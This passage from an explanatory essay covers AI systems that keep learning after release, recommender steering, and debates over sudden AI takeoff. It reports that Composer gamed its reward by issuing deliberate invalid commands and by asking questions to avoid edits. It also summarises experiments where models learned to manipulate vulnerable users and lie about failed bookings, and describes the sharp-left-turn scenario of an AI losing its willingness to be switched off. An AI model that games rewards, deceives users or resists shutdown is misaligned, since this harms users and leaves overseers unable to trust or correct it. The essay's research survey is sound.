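Only the last row would be new, and it combines properties that already exist separately. That supports the gradual view, though a combination can be far more useful than its parts. Oak Lab would have a strong case if its copy learned a job that a comparable model could not learn through any amount of notes and retraining, but nobody has shown this so far.

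Cursor relies on new base models rather than small updates for its largest improvements. The company says its Composer 2.5 agent is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing power. It expects that model to bring the "major leap in model capability."

### When users teach the wrong lesson

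A system that learns from its users is exposed to whatever they do. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed some users, who it said had coordinated to exploit a weakness it had overlooked. People had also discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, so it isn't clear how much of the abuse it had learned rather than merely repeated.

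Composer learned bad habits even though its users didn't attack it. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team caught this habit by monitoring how often Composer edited code. In both cases, people fixed the reward and Composer kept learning.

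Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each case of cheating becomes in effect a bug report. This works when users can see the failure and object to it. A programmer will notice that her code is missing, but people may give high ratings to an assistant that flatters them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The following week, OpenAI said it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable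 answers.

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update beforehand and people decided to release it, so the model wasn't learning continually. Automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Human approval didn't prevent the mistake, but people had the authority to restore the old version, which limited the damage.

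Faster updating would make that kind of repair harder. A company that released a version every five hours could have put out about fourteen more in the three days before OpenAI began its withdrawal. Each might have learned from conversations with a flattering model, so engineers would have had to work out how far to roll back. If every user had a separate model, there would be no single earlier version to restore.

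### What the law does with a moving target

People who test an AI system normally assume that the released version will be the same as the one they tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is therefore "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Safety reviews, test results and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of parameters, so an update can make them out of date.

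Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may be able to learn and so change while in use. This is optional, so a model with fixed parameters can also be an AI system. The definition doesn't include a scale of adaptiveness.

The Act does place an extra duty on developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, if those systems continue to learn after going on the market. The developers must deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data the system learns from next. If the software wrongly turns down everyone from a certain college, for example, it will never gather evidence that they could have done the job.

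A second distinction is between planned and unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they can keep learning within those limits without a new assessment each time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has adopted much the same solution. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, and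 a plan can allow the software to make some of them automatically.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow a version retrained on images from new scanners to go into use, provided that it still detects at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumours, however well it performed.

The FDA's rule separates changes covered by a manufacturer's approved plan from changes outside it, but plans can vary in how much they allow. One manufacturer might get permission for a single kind of retraining and another for several. As regulators gain confidence, they could approve broader plans without any change in the law, and people would then review fewer individual updates.

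## Does a recommender that learns freely start to steer its users?

A recommender, unlike software that looks for strokes in brain images, can change the people it learns from. Someone who watches twenty gardening videos may end up liking gardening more. If her new taste is easier to satisfy, the recommender will score better without getting better at finding what she originally wanted. A system that learned to cause such changes would be behaving in a new way.

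### When a worse first choice pays off

Suppose a site shows a person one item in each of two rounds. She clicks item A with probability 0.6 whenever she sees it. She clicks item B with probability 0.5, but seeing B first raises the chance that she clicks in the second round to 0.9.

A in both rounds: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 expected clicks

B first: 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected clicks

A recommender that maximizes only the next click shows A. One that maximizes the total of both clicks shows B, because B gets 0.1 fewer clicks now but 0.3 more later. Trial-and-error training makes B more likely because more clicks follow it, so the recommender doesn't need any concept of influence.

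Engineers usually set how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The system then tries to increase

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. At γ = 0 only the next click counts. In the example, B wins when 0.5 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which happens once γ exceeds one-third. An engineer could therefore change the recommender's choice by editing a single number. (Other viewers would have other probabilities, so across a whole site the same edit might change only some of the choices.)

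There are good reasons to make recommenders plan further ahead. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recommenders built around clicks and watch time often exploit passing impulses in ways that undermine long-term satisfaction and trust. A longer planning period lets the system take into account whether people come back. In 2018, YouTube's recommender was already adding up rewards over several hours.

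The numbers also don't show that B is bad for her. B might be the first lesson of a guitar course, or a post that turns a mildly annoyed reader into a furious one. It might not change her at all. If B is the first gardening video the site has ever shown her, her response may reveal a taste she always had, and the site can then choose better. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this process in a field experiment. A temporary campaign shows people content that the recommender rarely served them, the recommender learns from their responses, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends, even though the people themselves may not have changed. Clicks alone can't distinguish these cases.

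### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) examines the passage in which he says that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so pushing users toward extremes would get more clicks. He repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he argued that a recommender treats the person using it as part of its surroundings and learns to change how that person thinks.

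The argument has two gaps. First, a more predictable user doesn't necessarily click more, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Predictability helps only if the site has plenty of items that the user will predictably click. Second, something has to connect today's recommendation with later clicks. A program that maximises the chance of the next click gains nothing from a more predictable user next week, unless it plans ahead or some other process selects it based on its later results.

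Direct evidence was also thin. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They tested the idea on simulated users instead.

### What planners did to simulated users

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift toward tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. These assumptions built Russell's mechanism into the simulation. To test whether a recommender would find it, Carroll and colleagues compared a one-step recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan over many steps.

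| Recommender | Engagement | The same items, judged by users' original tastes | Judged by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step recommender, but with items that would have been worth nothing to users with their original tastes. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, though much less, so planning strengthened an existing effect.

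The penalty in the last row worked, but engagement fell below even the one-step level, so a company using it would have to give up some engagement. Someone also has to decide which changes in taste are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate, roughly, how people's tastes would develop without steering. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences relative to a baseline, but notes that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

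Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The same caution applies to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), which simulates political news recommendations. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one person, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing item and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Every right-wing item she sees makes her more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

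Annoying her might bring the recommender more clicks. At her original rate, thirty left-wing items would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing items were enough to bring her to the limit, they would get about one click and the remaining twenty, all left-wing, would get 15, for a total of about 16.

The recommender learned to do something similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing items and right-wing users mostly left-wing items. In the second half, it showed items the user now liked even more. It skipped the second stage for the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, and it used the same strategy on simulated users who weren't in its training.

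Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its choices differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition is good because it excludes changes of taste that happen by accident. But researchers can run that comparison only in a simulation, since nobody can stop real people from being affected by what they read.

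A much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever had drawn the most clicks, performed about as well. The planner could have done well without polarizing people as a strategy, but training kept leading it to do so. These results suggest that a company could forbid the strategy with little loss in performance, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' simulation the loss was substantial.

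Simulated users are also more passive than real ones. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice that their opinions are drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on their opinions. To support its model of users, the paper cites surveys in which people report choosing strategically what to watch or read.

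### Automatic tuning can have the same effect as planning

In these simulations, people told the recommender to plan ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a system could begin to act as if it were planning when nobody had told it to. That work is therefore more directly relevant to what happens when people hand over control.

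An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. If angry readers click more, a recommender could gain by making readers angry, but one that learns only from the next click may never connect the anger with its own earlier choices. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They tested whether it stayed hidden with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

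| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's objective to the present round's reward alone, and with ordinary training it defected, as they intended.

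They then added an automatic outer loop, in which many copies of the learner trained side by side. At regular intervals, the software replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varied their settings. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better, because their own previous move had improved their position. The software kept them, and in large groups cooperation often took over. The reward hadn't changed, and each copy was still supposed to ignore the future. (One common learning method failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, so making a system short-sighted is harder than setting γ to zero.)

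Krueger and colleagues also tried this on a toy news recommender. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers used the service less if its top stories didn't interest them. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, which can make prediction easier too, because a site can keep the readers it predicts well and lose the rest. The outer loop caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. In less accurate ones, it caused less.

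One remedy was to move the copies between separate environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier effects. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

YouTube's software agents form an outer loop of this general kind, since they try many configurations and favour those that do well with live users. If a configuration did well partly because it had changed those users during the test, the agents would still favour it. Engineers who choose between versions using live tests can make the same mistake. But the agents run far more experiments, so automation would speed up an existing selection process and remove people who might have asked why a version was doing well.

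### Language models that learn from approval

A language model has more ways to influence people than a recommender does, because it can write anything to the person who is about to rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the situations they tested. In each of several rounds, the model talked to users played by another language model, then learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

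In one situation the user was tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. In another the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few cycles the chatbot was encouraging drug use in the first situation and claiming in the second that the booking had succeeded. Its behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

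Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about drugs, and others like them, with only 2 per cent of users rewarding that kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

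The usual safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). The harmful models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

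These conversations lasted only one or two steps, so manipulation doesn't require a long planning period. When deceiving someone earns a good rating immediately, training for immediate reward already favors deception. Williams and colleagues also tried planning over as many as ten steps, but this added little harm, probably because their training became unstable.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their situations unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users is also consistent with these results, although training on ratings was only one of several changes in that update.

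Later work has begun to measure manipulation in people more carefully. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions change, since a model might use these techniques often but ineffectively. Researchers could check whether Williams and colleagues' result holds in people by taking both measurements before and after a model learns from users' ratings.

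### Real feeds and real opinions

There is more evidence from real users for recommenders, most of it about politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content. Guess and colleagues measured the effects between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant change in polarization or political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied the same election in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They concluded that people saw a lot of content from sources that shared their politics, but that it didn't polarize them.

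*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of YouTube and Google Search have likewise found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content. Researchers can also audit a recommender by recording what it shows to artificial accounts. This tests whether it leads a certain kind of viewer toward more extreme material, but it can't measure changes in opinion because artificial accounts have no opinions.

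Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test of its effect, because people it had already influenced may not return to their earlier views. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

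| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

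Switching the algorithm on made opinion more conservative, mainly among Republicans and independents, while switching it off had no clear effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other (affective polarization).

The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users started following those activists. They would then keep seeing the activists' posts in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

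This makes Meta's results less reassuring, because a test that removes an algorithm can miss effects that outlast it. It also means that switching off a recommender doesn't necessarily undo its effects. But the evidence for the asymmetry isn't conclusive. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part. X and Facebook also differ in content and ownership.

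Researchers can change even affective polarization by altering the feed directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered posts for 1,256 X users over ten days, so that some saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others saw fewer. This changed how participants felt about the two parties, and greater exposure to such posts immediately increased sadness and anger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found a similar immediate effect. People felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. It is less clear whether such feelings last.

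Experiments on individual users can also miss effects that reach all users. If angry posts spread further, people may write more of them, and then even users with chronological feeds will see more anger.

### These experiments don't compare degrees of autonomy

These experiments all compare one feed with another, not a closely supervised recommender with one that learns more freely, so they can't show that removing people makes steering worse. X's feed in 2023 still depended heavily on hand-engineered features and weights, and its published code shows no long-term plan for changing anyone's politics. The feed seems to have shifted opinion as a side effect of choosing engaging posts.

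Recommenders therefore influence users even when they are not autonomous. Long planning periods and automatic selection could make this influence stronger or more systematic. The simulations show how, but their designers gave the simulated users tastes that were easy to change.

A company could test this on real users without building a new system. It could give two groups the same recommender and vary only how far ahead it plans. A second pair of groups could differ only in whether people or software choose the updates. The company would also have to survey users away from the site about their tastes and opinions, before the test and for months afterwards, because clicks alone would not show whether the recommender had satisfied users' tastes or changed them.

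## Could a gradual loss of human involvement cause a sudden change?

Where companies have automated parts of a recommender, performance has mostly improved by a few per cent or less. Those results don't settle what would happen if they automated the rest, because a cause that grows gradually can still have a sudden effect.

### The last human steps

Suppose a company needs 100 days of work to design, build and test a new version of its recommender, and software can do some of this work 100 times faster than people. If software takes over a share a of the work and does it s times faster, then

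total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

| Share automated | Days of human work | Days of software work | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100 times |

Automating the last one per cent of the work doubles the project's speed, just as automating the first half does. This last part matters even more when the software is faster. If software were 10,000 times faster than people, the project would run 99 times faster while people still did one per cent of the work, and 10,000 times faster once they did none.

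This bottleneck model is probably the simplest argument for a special moment when people leave. But it predicts a jump only if people give up the last steps together. If the human share of the work halves every year, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, the speed-up (with s = 100) rises from 9 to 17, 29 and 45, less than doubling each year. If people hand over the last 10 per cent all at once, it rises from 9 to 100.

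The formula also holds only if the steps happen one after another and the human steps take as long as before. In practice, staff freed by automation can help with the remaining work. Even after the last engineer has left, live tests on users may limit the project's speed. If a test like Alibaba's takes seven of the 100 days, the project runs less than 13 times faster. A company in this position gets a large jump in speed from removing people only if it was waiting for their work and not for user tests.

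### Improvements that lead to more improvements

Recursive self-improvement needs different arithmetic, because each gain also helps to produce the next. Suppose every improvement leads to r further improvements of the same size. One improvement then brings a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, there is no limit. This is a threshold in the strict sense, and a gradual withdrawal of people could carry a system across it. Agents that have to wait for an engineer to interpret each result might have an r of 0.9, and the same agents without the wait might have an r of 1.1.

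However, r can pass 1 without any dramatic immediate change. After ten rounds, the total is about 7 if r is 0.9 and about 19 if r is 1.1. After fifty rounds, the totals are about 10 and nearly 1,300. If a round takes a month, the two systems would be hard to tell apart in the first few months but clearly different after four years. If a round takes an hour, the same difference appears in about two days. Whether people would experience the change as sudden therefore depends largely on the length of a round, which the formula leaves out.

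The main objection to the feedback model is that r doesn't stay constant. People and agents usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Kuaishou's agents, for example, made nearly all their gains in the first six of 16 days. So r could start above 1 and later fall below it, causing a burst of progress that then fades.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Gradual improvement can also cause a sudden loss of human involvement, which reverses the usual story. Suppose an agent has to complete n steps, one mistake ruins the result, and each step succeeds with probability p. The agent completes the whole task with probability

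pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step the success rate is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. A company wouldn't let the 95 per cent agent do the job alone, but it might well leave the 99.9 per cent agent unsupervised, even though its reliability per step is less than five percentage points higher. If several companies reach that point in the same year, many supervisors could lose their role within a short time.

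Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. Some mistakes are harmless, and a good agent finds and fixes others. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99.9 per cent per step, so it becomes dependable sooner than the raw error rate suggests. Mistakes can also cluster when an agent misunderstands the task at the start.

Even if the formula were exact, it would give different dates for different kinds of work. An agent with 99 per cent reliability per step completes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time. To do as well on a 100-step task, it needs 99.9 per cent reliability per step, and on a 1,000-step task, 99.99 per cent. If developers cut the error rate tenfold every three years, the tasks that agents could do dependably would become ten times longer over the same period. The transition in each job would be fairly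 abrupt, but the range of jobs that agents could do alone would widen steadily.

### Why a test can show a jump

The same arithmetic affects how researchers measure progress. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly as developers made them larger. Smaller models scored near zero on a test, then a larger one did well. Researchers called these "emergent abilities", and some took them as a warning that larger models could have dangerous abilities nobody had foreseen.

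A test with five-digit answers might give a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time would then score about 3 per cent. If its accuracy per digit rose to 70 per cent, it would score about 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would score about 59 per cent. If the test gave partial credit for each correct digit, the scores would be 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with no jump.

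In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps arose this way. When they gave models partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden improvements became smooth.

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

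All-or-nothing scoring is still sometimes the right choice. For example, a bank transfer is no use if only four of the five digits are correct. If only complete success is useful, then usefulness does rise steeply, and partial credit shows only that people could have predicted the rise. Predicting it still matters, because a company that tracks an agent's errors per step has a better chance of preparing than one that waits for the first finished task.

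### Fizzle or explode

The best-known argument for a sudden change is based on feedback. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument in 2008. He argued that evolution produced human brains and those brains produced science, but scientists couldn't use their discoveries to rebuild their own brains. An AI that improved its own design could use each improvement to make further ones.

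Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was unlikely to produce steady growth. In the feedback model, progress dies out if r is clearly below 1 and keeps accelerating if r is clearly above it. Smooth, manageable self-improvement would need returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

This is a good argument about a system that improves entirely by itself, but AI has never done so. When r is below 1, progress can still continue for decades if companies keep adding researchers and computers. Steady progress then reflects steady investment and requires no coincidence. The argument becomes more relevant as people contribute less relative to machines.

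Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Hanson held that most progress comes from many small innovations and very little from a few deep insights. People in many places make these innovations and copy or buy one another's. He therefore doubted that a single project could suddenly improve fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

A hundred innovations that each improve a system by 2 per cent make it about seven times better overall, though no single one accounts for much of the gain. The YouTube agents' gains were similarly small, most of them well under 1 per cent. But small innovations can arrive quickly. If people produce a hundred of them in ten years and machines produce the next hundred in a month, progress has become far faster without a big insight. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against one project pulling far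 ahead than against the whole field accelerating. He thought that intelligent machines might one day make the world economy double in weeks or months.

### Weaker versions first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that has a slightly smaller effect. Many companies want useful AI, so they will use the weaker version as soon as it is worth having, and the world will already have changed by the time the stronger version arrives.

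Even a change described as gradual could be fast enough that many people would call it a turning point. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has grown at any time in recorded history.

His argument seems to have a gap when tasks are long. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time comes before one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time, but it almost always fails at a 100-step job, so by itself it is nearly worthless. Human involvement can make up for much of this weakness. If a person checks the work every ten steps, the 95 per cent agent gets through about 60 per cent of these stretches without a mistake, and the person can correct the others. Companies can therefore earn something from weak agents for years,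 and learn how they fail, before they let any agent work alone. Meta uses its engineering agent in roughly this way, with people approving its plans and budgets.

So Christiano's argument works best while people and machines share the work. It gives less assurance about an ability that is useful only when complete, or one that a company develops privately without selling weaker versions.

### The "sharp left turn"

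Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes a sudden change that doesn't depend on self-improvement. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that performs well far outside what it was trained on. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

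Soares's main evidence is the human species. Natural selection didn't favour our ancestors for building rockets, but people reached the Moon. Using machines, humans jumped far beyond other animals on measures such as air speed, altitude and cargo carried. He points out that they did so without understanding or redesigning their own brains, so a species or a machine could make such a jump without recursive self-improvement.

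Soares also expects alignment, which means that a system pursues what its developers want, to fail just as ability spreads. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system tends to learn them whatever its task, but that nothing comparable pushes its aims toward those of its developers. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason, that reality "hits back" at a false belief but not at a wrong goal.

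Soares imagines a team that trains an AI on games and simulations and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game. The team takes this as evidence that people will be able to switch it off. After the sharp left turn, the AI's skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to be switched off doesn't. Its performance would jump, and people would lose the ability to correct it.

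It is hard to know in advance what would count against this prediction. Soares concedes that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an "inconvenient property" of his view. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he doesn't specify the levels. This doesn't make him wrong, but it means that good behaviour in current systems is weak evidence for either side.

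### Does human evolution tell us anything about AI?

Christiano also addresses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in his essay. He argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it left large gains that were easy to make once that ability began to matter. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook gains of that size.

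The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a more detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He attributes the human leap to a peculiar inefficiency in evolution. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only the genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly.

To estimate how much learning was wasted, Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second for twenty years. That comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This speedup didn't require a sudden improvement in human brains.

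AI developers have no such reserve to release, according to Pope. They already use most of their computing power to train large models, which corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and relatively little to search for better designs. They also use so much more computing power for each new model that preserving everything from the previous one wouldn't speed up progress much.

This is a convincing reason not to infer from the history of our species that AI will make a sudden jump, but it doesn't rule one out. Pope allows for fast change if AI systems start seeking out their own training data or doing AI research. With AI research, he thinks progress could speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more than people. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to give people more opportunity to experiment.

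Language models still resemble the animals in Pope's account in one way, since they forget most of what they learn in conversations. Pooling those lessons might therefore cause a sudden gain after all. It would probably be much smaller than the one in human evolution, because notes and retraining already save some of the lessons.

### Byrnes and learning that needs no checker

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to the claim about self-teaching systems. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he places the sudden change at the point where AI becomes capable of open-ended autonomous learning. An example of such learning is a group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and could come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data.

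Byrnes thinks this kind of progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them. AlphaGo Zero did all three for Go, using the results of games to select. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can do the selecting.

Law, military strategy and running a business have no such checker. People make progress there partly because they can judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know, and they get better at this with practice. Byrnes calls this ability "discernment". He accepts that language models have some of it, but wrote in January 2025 that released models couldn't select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. For example, a model could reject a bad idea during a conversation, but that didn't remove the idea from its permanent knowledge.

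Byrnes thinks Pope's argument deals with how well people transmit ideas but neglects how people select ideas and build on them. Language models are already good at transmitting ideas. Byrnes also rejects the suggestion that an AI could learn only as fast as it gathered new data. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements, which he takes as a sign that discernment is valuable.

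Byrnes doesn't mean AI systems that do AI research, either. In the discussion below his essay, he compares those to early humans who breed more intelligent descendants. Actual humans have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, but they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning.

A reader replied that ability has grown fairly smoothly with computing power. If each new model is only 10 per cent more capable than the last, developers can find and fix problems as they go. Byrnes answered that trends from before the transition can't show what happens after it. Both have a point, but Byrnes's claim is much harder to test if no evidence from before the transition counts. One possible early sign of the transition would be a system that kept improving for months, without new data or human corrections, at tasks no program can check.

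The recommender agents at Alibaba are a partial example, since they build on lessons from their own experiments, but selection is based on an automatic score. If the missing ability is discernment, it may also come in degrees, as it does in people, in which case developers could add it gradually.

Byrnes thinks one training run with a better method might produce his sharp left turn, but he would bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps over a couple of years. Even at that pace, it would be a change in kind. People would have time to notice and respond, though he expects them to waste it.

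### Estimates of a software explosion

Other researchers have tried to use numbers instead of analogies. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a world in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, with no increase in computing hardware. They conclude from past progress that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also find possible ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power needed for experiments.

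Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what would follow. Their main inputs are:

- how much automation speeds up software research at first
- how much progress further research effort brings
- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit
- how quickly the benefit of extra AI researchers falls when many work in parallel

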